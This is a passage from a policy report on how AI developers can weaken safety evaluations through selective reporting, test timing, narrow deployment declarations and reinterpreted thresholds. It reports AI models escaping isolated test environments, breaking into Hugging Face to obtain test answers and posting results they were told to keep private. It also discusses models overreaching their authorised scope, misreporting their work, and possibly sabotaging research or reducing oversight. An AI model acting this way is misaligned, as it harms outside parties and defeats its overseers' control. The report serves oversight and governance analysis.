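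One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), comes close to this rule. The company promises to prepare the tested version to account for the tools and supporting software a particular attacker might use. This is sensible, but the company must guess what attackers will have, and software for AI agents improves quickly. A developer that wants a low score could deliberately underestimate attackers' tools. Publishing the tools and software used in the test, or at least comparing them with a public set, would let others check the guess.

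### How hard the testers try

The score also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, including how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts. It will probably fail if testers allow one attempt, but with ten independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The relevant figure depends on the danger. Someone looking for a software flaw can run the model ten times and discard the nine failures, because it is easy to check whether an attack works. But someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may not know which of ten answers is correct, and trying them all could take months. Testers should therefore allow as many attempts as a realistic attacker could make use of.

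The same applies to the amount of computing a model uses for each answer. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 system card gives an example of good practice. The standard reasoning version was already near the High threshold in biology, and working on a problem several times in parallel can raise scores, so OpenAI also ran its biological tests on GPT-5-thinking-pro, which works this way. The extra test would have mattered less if the standard version had scored far below the threshold.

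### Repeating a test until it passes

Extra attempts by the model usually raise its score, but repeating the whole test can lower the published score if the developer picks the lowest result.

Celotex did the equivalent with thermal tests of its insulation. The industry standard required the company to measure its boards' thermal conductivity at least once every 24 hours, and to declare a value that at least 90% of its production would meet. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, by 2009 at the latest Celotex was taking several measurements a day, keeping the most favourable and not declaring the rest. An internal memo from that year described how to keep an auditor from finding evidence of this. Even if each measurement was accurate, the selection made the insulation look better than it was.

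A model's test score also varies from run to run, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a model's true score, meaning its average over a very large number of runs, is 52, and the threshold is 50. Suppose also that its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is about what a test of 280 pass-or-fail tasks would produce if the model had a 52% chance of passing each. About 25% of runs would then fall below the threshold.

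A developer that runs the test ten times is much more likely to get a score below the threshold. Each run has about a 75% chance of landing above it, so the chance that all ten do is 0.75^10, or about 5%. At least one run falls below the threshold the other 95% of the time. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 47 on average, and the developer could publish it as a comfortable pass without altering any data.

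| Number of runs | Chance that at least one is below 50 | Chance that the average of all runs is below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 12% |
| 5 | 77% | 7% |
| 10 | 95% | 2% |

The last column shows why developers should report every run. If they publish all the scores, anyone can take the average, and extra runs bring that average closer to the true score. After ten runs, the model has only a 2% chance of passing by luck, whereas selective reporting of the same runs would make a false pass almost certain.

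Reporting all runs also protects honest developers. If a model's true score is 48, one run in four will be above the threshold by chance, and in ten runs at least one almost certainly will be. A rule that imposed the duty after any single high score would therefore penalize developers for testing more often. If the rule used the average of all runs instead, developers would gain nothing by running fewer tests.

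The average should only be used for runs that share the same method. If five runs used a poor prompt and five a good one, their average would understate what someone with the good prompt could do. The developer should first find the most effective prompt and tools and then measure the score with fresh runs. If it reused the runs it had used to choose the prompt, some of the high score would be due to luck.

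A full report must include runs that the developer stopped early. Suppose a technician watches the results come in and stops any run heading for a score of 55, citing a network fault. The scores from the completed runs would then look reassuringly low. Real faults occur, so the developer should record the reason for each stopped run and the score up to that point.

A test can also include rules for repeats. In the European fire test that Arconic used, the laboratory burns three samples and averages the results. If the average fails, the manufacturer may submit two more samples. The laboratory then drops the highest and lowest of the five results and averages the other three. The manufacturer therefore cannot keep adding samples or choose which results count.

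An AI developer could write a similar rule before testing starts and lodge it with a regulator. For plans that have to stay secret, *Evaluation Cards* mentions publishing a hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash does not reveal the plan, but if the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A developer could still run the test in secret first and then commit to whichever plan gave the best result. It could also withhold an entire evaluation, which is a matter of selective publication.

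### The date of the test

Banks have long made themselves look smaller on reporting dates. International rules limit how much a bank may borrow by requiring its leverage ratio, which is its capital divided by its total assets, to be at least 3%. A bank with $3 billion of capital and $110 billion of assets has a ratio of 2.7%. If it reduces its assets to $100 billion on the last day of the quarter, it can report exactly 3% and then expand again the next morning.

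Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, measured this in the American market for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. Using confidential daily data, he found that banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of this market at the end of each quarter, about 10% of that part and more than twice the fall during the 2008 financial crisis. Many foreign banks calculated their leverage ratio from their balance sheet on the final day of the quarter, while American banks used an average over the quarter. This difference is strong evidence that the reporting rule caused the dips, although it doesn't establish the intent of any particular bank.

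In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded by asking banks to disclose ratios based on daily averages of these loans as well as on quarter-end figures. A bank that shrinks for one day in a 90-day quarter hardly changes its average.

A developer could schedule a model's evaluation for the week before it adds a search tool or loosens a filter. It might do so for ordinary reasons, since products change often and the test has to happen on some day. Averaging results over time, as is done for banks, would be a poor remedy, because a model that is dangerous for one month in three can do serious harm in that month. A duty to retest after significant changes would work better, especially if an authority could also choose a few test dates without notice.

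Developers can also test at regular intervals. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training. The company planned to combine these intervals with a safety buffer, so that it would get a warning before a model reached the real threshold.

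The longer the interval between tests, the larger the buffer has to be. If a model's score rises by 2 points a month and the developer tests every three months, the score can rise by 6 points between tests. With a threshold of 50, the warning level would have to be 44. If the developer tests once a year, the score could rise by 24 points, and the warning level would have to be 26. Progress is rarely this steady, so a cautious developer would add a further margin.

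Not every framework sets an interval between evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one framework 0% for evaluation frequency because the framework specifies neither a fixed period nor an increase in effective compute. The company says only that it "typically" repeats evaluations when a model is near the end of training or has finished it. This wording lets staff test at sensible moments, but it gives no way to tell when a test is overdue.

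Tests just before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, before OpenAI had released them publicly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued in Axios that evaluators should test models during training, because a model that pursues harmful aims could already do damage at that stage.

### How long outside testers get

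The date of a test also determines how long testers have before the release. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allowed six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 but only days for o3 in 2025. People involved described the later testing as less thorough and short of resources. OpenAI said automated tests had made its testing more efficient, which is plausible for tests that a computer can score. Automation helps less with inventing new attacks or following up a strange result.

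Outside evaluators have little power to demand more time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. He attributes short testing periods and restricted access to this dependence. Money also limits how hard evaluators can test. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said that a harder cyber test would require his firm to buy information about unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

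A short testing period tends to lower the score, because the testers have less time to find good prompts and tools. It also makes the score noisier if they have to leave out tasks. In the example above, 280 tasks gave a typical error of 3 points. With only 30 of them, the error rises to about 9 points, and the score is almost useless for telling whether a model is slightly above or below the threshold.

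A regulator could put the burden of this uncertainty on the developer by passing a model only if testers are 95% confident that its true score is below 50. The model would then have to score about 45 or less if the error were 3 points, and about 35 or less if it were 9. This would give a developer with a model near the threshold a reason to allow testers more time, whereas under a simple cut-off of 50 for the measured score, it may prefer less thorough testing.

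This rule would correct for the noise but not for weak elicitation. If the testers needed two weeks to find the prompt that elicits an ability but had only two days, their runs could all produce similar scores that are too low. A regulator would also need to set a minimum testing period and let evaluators state in the published report what they had no time to try.

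## Limiting the declared deployment

Even a thorough test of the right version can lead to weak safeguards if the developer describes the model's use too narrowly. Many safety duties depend on who will use a model and in what conditions, as well as on what it can do. A developer can declare that only its staff will use a model, that a release is just a preview, that only vetted customers will get access, or that the public will get a version with stronger safeguards. Any of these declarations can describe a real restriction that lowers risk. It becomes partitioning when actual use is wider than declared, or when the restriction removes a duty but not the danger that the duty was meant to address.

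### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a more fuel-efficient version of an older airliner. Its larger engines made the nose pitch up during a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew manoeuvre that matters for certification but isn't normally part of passenger flights. Boeing therefore added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushes the nose down by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail. The Department of Justice described what happened next in a statement of facts attached to its 2021 agreement with Boeing.

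Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had to approve the aircraft. One decided whether it was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Level B training took a few hours on a computer or tablet, while Level D required a full-flight simulator. Boeing aimed to design the aircraft so that pilots would need no more than Level B, because this would save airlines a lot of money. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

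In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which included takeoff and landing speeds. It told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness, but not the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, assuming that Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

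That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot saw MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that no one had told them. According to the statement of facts, both then deliberately didn't tell the training group about the change. A week later the chief pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the group's report, saying that it operated outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January 2017. The group agreed. Its final report required only Level B training and left out MCAS. The manuals for American airlines' pilots also left it out. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

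### What remains contested about MCAS

Boeing admitted in the 2021 agreement to conspiring to defraud the United States, but no trial of the company tested the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal.

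Prosecutors made another deal in May 2025, this time without a conviction, partly because they thought a jury might acquit. Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, and in November the judge dismissed the charge. An appeals court refused to revive the case in March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families*, 2026) and declined to rehear the families' appeals in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

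The chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, did go to trial, and in 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the wider range and that his message was a complaint about the simulator. Stacey Klein, an FAA official, testified that Forkner had lied to her about when MCAS would activate, the Star-Telegram reported. His lawyers replied that he had told her what he knew.

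It is also unclear how many people inside the FAA knew about the 2016 change that made MCAS more powerful. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describes an inspector general's finding that flight-test staff knew about it. Key certification engineers said they did not know, and neither did the staff responsible for pilot training.

None of this casts doubt on the main events. Boeing gave the training group a narrow description of MCAS, then expanded what MCAS did, and the group set its requirement using the old description. The dispute is about who knew of the change and whether they deliberately concealed it.

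An AI developer could make the same mistake without lying at the start. Suppose it tells a regulator that an AI agent will work only on an isolated network, and the regulator agrees to light safeguards. Engineers later connect the agent to customers' systems and tell the company's security team, but not the officials who agreed to the safeguards. To prevent this, the regulator could make its approval lapse as soon as the declared conditions change, and require the developer to report the change to those officials.

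### Releases labelled "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and let anyone use it for free. It published no information about safety tests at the time, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the report when it launched the production version.

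*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called this an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits. About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, a short form of system card. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, a governance expert, found its safety information "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was generally available.

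The delay followed from Google's general policy of publishing technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, which Gülen (2025) explained in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. Under such a policy, the company's label for a release determines when the report is due.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaching trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google had earlier declined to confirm the institute's involvement.

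The public had access to the model before Google published any safety report. Google denies breaking a promise, and whether it did depends on how one reads its commitments. There is no evidence that it chose the label to delay the report.

A developer can reduce exposure by limiting who gets a preview, but not by labeling it "experimental". Ten thousand invited testers using a model for three weeks amount to 210,000 user-days, compared with 2.1 billion if the developer opens the same preview to 100 million people.

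Previews are useful because outside users find faults that staff miss. The model may also change before the final release, which would make a full report on the preview out of date. But the developer could publish a short report on the first day of the preview, listing the tests it had finished, their results and the tests still to come. A rule could require this report as soon as anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the developer calls the release.

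### One model under different safeguards

In 2026 the leading developers began giving different groups of customers different access to the same model. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find very large numbers of software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations early access so that defenders could get ahead of attackers.

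Two months later Anthropic publicly released Fable, which Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes as a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. The later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share one underlying model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards.

Some of Fable's safeguards pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. For example, when someone used Fable 5 to develop advanced AI, a less capable model could answer without the user knowing. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that business customers' software would receive a reason for the fallback.

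A hidden fallback would also mislead testers. Suppose the stronger model solves 70% of 100 tasks and the weaker one solves 20%. If the safeguard sends 40 of the tasks to the weaker model, the expected score is 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2 = 50. Testers who could not see the fallback might mistake this for the stronger model's score.

The safeguard has to hold because users could reach the stronger model's capabilities if it failed. In June 2026 Amazon warned American officials about a jailbreak (a way of getting around Fable's safeguards) that could expose the model's cyber capabilities. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the models offline entirely.

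OpenAI divided access by function when it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Astra would be broadly available, but that its most powerful cyber functions would at first be limited to trusted testers. OpenAI had already placed the model at Critical and treated this limit as one of the safeguards, not as an argument that Astra was below its threshold.

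A developer could reverse that reasoning and apply the public version's lower score to the trusted testers' version. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done this. A developer can rule it out by reporting the results and safeguards for every tier in the system card.

### The case for tiers

Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use it to attack others. Ten million public users would include about 100 such people, while a random sample of 2,000 customers would have about a 2% chance of including even one. An attacker has more reason than most people to apply, so real applicants are not a random sample, but a company can check applicants' identities and employers and close accounts that are used suspiciously.

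Early access also gives defenders time to repair flaws. If a model can find 10,000 flaws in widely used software and engineers can repair 500 a week, a 12-week head start lets them repair 6,000 before attackers get a similar model, compared with 2,000 for a four-week head start.

How long the head start lasts depends partly on competitors. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, the engineer Chip Huyen, quoted by The Decoder, doubted that this was useful because others could easily replicate the work, though she thought it might set a helpful precedent. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, similarly told Axios in 2026 that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market. Frontier models are now much harder to replicate than GPT-2 was, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

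### Four ways in which a model can cause harm

The arguments for tiers are mostly about misuse by the public. A model can also cause harm when vetted users or staff misuse it, when someone steals it, or when it takes harmful actions on its own. The table shows how much each limit reduces each of these risks.

| Limit | Misuse by the public | Misuse by vetted users or staff | Theft of the model | Harmful actions by the model itself |
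|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Almost eliminated | Customers cannot misuse it, but staff can, often with fewer safeguards | Little change | Little change; worse if staff give the model wide permissions |
| "Preview" label, open to everyone | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Vetted customers only | Falls sharply if customers do not share access | Remains; depends on vetting and monitoring | Little change | Falls if the model does fewer or less risky tasks |
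| Public version with safeguards, full version for vetted users | Falls while the safeguards hold | Remains for the full version | Little change; a thief gets the model without its filters | Little change unless the safeguards also monitor the model's actions |

Only the first column improves reliably. Staff may have access to more dangerous models than customers do, because evaluations often need "helpful-only" models, which developers have trained or adjusted not to refuse. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how a malicious employee could remove a model's safety filters and use the model for a cyberattack, or get it to send its own weights to a foreign government. It also says AI companies' security is poor, so outsiders might break in.

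Vetting can fail too. Kutuzov, in *Particularly dangerous*, cites a report by Bloomberg that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos.

Outside testing of the restricted version matters for the same reason, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before release. In 2025 the company had described giving government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Neither side has said whether the institute will receive the model later.

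Limiting a deployment can reduce risk and still leave a serious amount. Suppose a developer estimates the risk from a public release at 100 units, of which 50 come from public misuse, 10 from vetted users and staff, 20 from theft and 20 from the model's own actions. Keeping the model internal removes the 50 units from public misuse and leaves 50. If engineers then give the model wider permissions because no customer is involved, and this doubles the risk from its own actions, the total rises to 70. The internal model is still safer than the public release, but a rule that applies only to released models would cover none of the remaining 70 units.

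### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models had cheated on a test of cyber ability. One was not yet released, and the other was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails. They escaped from an isolated environment, gained internet access and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The database included the answers to the test.

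The attack harmed another company, even though the public had never had access to either version and no customer had asked for the attack. People disagree about whether the break-in showed a Critical capability, but it does show that a model can harm outsiders before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident in Transformer to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

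This happened in an evaluation, which most people would not call a deployment, but a rule for internal use has to cover evaluations as well as everyday work. Testers often have to remove a model's guardrails to see its full ability, so the most revealing tests can also be the most dangerous. The rule must require testers to isolate the test and monitor the model during it.

A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model, told to keep its benchmark results private, had hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. The company took that model out of use, improved its safeguards and redeployed it internally, according to one of its safety researchers. Transformer calculated that OpenAI disclosed this incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

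Anthropic and Meta have also described models escaping from isolated environments during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts depend on how many tests the institute ran on each model and under what conditions, so they do not show which company's models are safer.

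Withholding a release can still prevent this kind of harm. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persist when a task becomes difficult. Withholding the model protects customers from its overreach, but it would fully protect outsiders only if OpenAI also restricted what the model could access in internal work.

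### How internal models affect released ones

An internal model can also affect the public through the products it helps to build. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release but which staff used heavily for programming, multi-step tasks and generating data. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

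Suppose an internal model writes part of the training code for a public one and introduces a subtle fault. It might alter figures, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers away from a useful experiment. Transformer suggests this could happen as a side effect of a model trying too hard to follow its instructions, for example by reducing oversight that gets in the way of its task. Such small changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary research mistakes. They would also reach the public through a model that had its own safety report and had passed its own tests.

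Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, has argued for almost the reverse of the usual arrangement. He wrote that if the aim is to slow down AI that improves itself, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. This would limit the use of a model to build its successor but would not prevent public misuse, so it addresses a different danger from Anthropic's tiers.

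### What the rules require for internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost the same wording on internal use. A developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It must also review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Developers have room to judge what counts as extensive, and one might regard use by 200 engineers as a limited trial even if they worked with the model all day.

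SB 53 also requires the largest developers to report the risks of internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. According to Transformer, a single adviser in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and has no power to make a company change anything.

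Neither law sets a minimum standard, which is their main weakness. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, said that companies must publish more about their safety practices but that the practices don't have to meet any particular standard of quality. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, New York's Department of Financial Services could issue regulations on what the reports must contain. The outside audits in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own plan but won't assess the plan's quality.

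Incident reporting also has high thresholds. Mackenzie Arnold argued that the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not have been reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law. If he is right, a developer could describe its internal risks every quarter and still not have to report that its models had broken into another company.

In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. These commitments cover more of the pathways in the table than a rule about public release would. But the main report on a model is due when the developer places it on the European market, so a model kept inside the company might never have one.

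Some companies' own policies go further. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. A developer could still split that use into many small trials, each below what it considers large-scale. Adding up the staff, agents and compute across all the trials would prevent this, just as adding up linked training runs prevents a developer from dividing its compute count among them.

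### "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe"

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources described a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use, and some of them thought companies should stop training new models altogether. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they said about particular models.

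Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and cited a recent model whose pre-training it had delayed to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's statement matters because the company would benefit from the opposite view. If internal use counted as safe, a developer could withhold its strongest model from customers, avoid most duties tied to release, and still use the model to write code and design its successor. But the statement is not a binding commitment, and it does not specify when the safeguards for internal use must be in place.

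Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes proposals to let outsiders benefit from a powerful model through products for business, science and mathematics, without giving them direct access to it. A customer might submit a mathematical problem and receive a proof, with no way to ask the model for anything else. This would make public misuse much harder, but the company would still have to guard the weights and control what the model did while it worked. If a rule applied only to models available to customers, the developer might argue that it had released a proof service and that the model was still internal.

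## Rereading the threshold and selecting what is reported

A developer that tests the right version of a model thoroughly and declares its use accurately can still avoid a duty by interpreting the threshold so that the result falls outside it, rewriting the threshold, or publishing only some of the results. Developers write most capability thresholds themselves, and no outside body has to approve their interpretation before a release.

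### How OpenAI read its own rule

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this activated "the associated safeguards".

For a model at that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. These guard against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. Late in the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal deployment at High. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as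 a cyberattack, without human direction. It said it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

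OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. The spokesperson also said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and forbids it from making misleading statements about its compliance. The law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI's note would therefore help the company defend itself against a charge of misleading the public, but would not settle whether the company had followed its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

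The violation remains an allegation. The California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation, and Nolan's July follow-up on the dispute mentioned no ruling or penalty.

### What the wording supports

The words "in conjunction with" do appear in OpenAI's 2025 framework, but in a column that describes the risk. Two other passages support the critics. The next column lists the required safeguards, including those against misalignment, with no condition about autonomy. A separate table, in its entry on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.

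OpenAI's best argument is that the threshold in that column is meant to address the risk of a model getting around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. A model that can't work alone for long is much less likely to do that.

An appendix to the framework supports a reading between the two. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, with evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On this reading, the duty applies to every High cyber model, and OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model lacks autonomy. Under the reading in OpenAI's note, the company needs the safeguards only if the model has autonomy. Showing a lack of autonomy would have been difficult in February, when, as OpenAI acknowledged in the card, it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies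 such as TerminalBench.

The definitions also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyber operations, which is one of the ways a model can qualify as High. A model that could do this would already have much of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy.

Outside testers found evidence for both sides, and OpenAI published it in the card. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

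Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. The same approach would suit safety frameworks. A developer that found an ambiguity in its framework would apply the stricter reading to the model it was about to release and clarify the wording for later models.

Another developer, xAI, argued that its honesty threshold did not apply to one of its models because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws on the Midas Project's monitoring and reports that xAI published a rule in August 2025 barring the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released the coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater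 with models that act on their own, as coding models do.

### Did an internal model reach Critical?

A similar argument began in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) describes the case for classifying at least one of these models as Critical. Calvin thought the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading would put the models at that level. He pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried several lines of attack and combined multiple zero-day exploits, which use flaws nobody has yet repaired.

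One of the two ways to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold involves unknown flaws in many critical systems and requires exploits "of all severity levels". Johnston acknowledged that this wording left room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the operating system. A break-in at one company is also weak evidence about "many" systems.

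The other route is easier to apply to the incident because it doesn't require a particular severity or number of systems. Under it, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel strategy for a complete cyberattack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The disagreement would then be over whether the strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, and OpenAI's text defines neither term precisely enough to settle this.

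OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. OpenAI wrote in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It added that Astra, an upcoming model it was still assessing, had played no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The August post did not name this prototype, so it is unclear whether "previous models" included it.

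The classification matters because OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company paused after the incident. OpenAI stopped using frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. These measures may have achieved part of what a halt would have done, but OpenAI chose their scope and length itself.

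Johnston also returned to the February dispute. He argued that, whatever GPT-5.3-Codex could do, the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI should have had the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. It has since expanded the monitoring. The August statement confirms a gap in coverage but does not establish that OpenAI had broken its framework.

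### Treating a model as over the line when tests cannot rule it out

Interpretation can also make a duty apply sooner. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI had identified three skills that severe cyberattacks require and tested for each: finding advanced flaws, automating a complete attack, and working consistently enough to attack at scale. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, which OpenAI regarded as necessary for High but not sufficient.

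This approach makes sense when the measured difference between models is small. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the consistency test, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so the newer model succeeded in about three more of the 102 attempts. Chance could easily produce that difference. The evidence from simulated networks was clearer, because GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed only eight.

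Precaution also lets a developer act before the evidence is complete. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it immediately paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, so some restrictions were in force more than three weeks before it classified the model as Critical.

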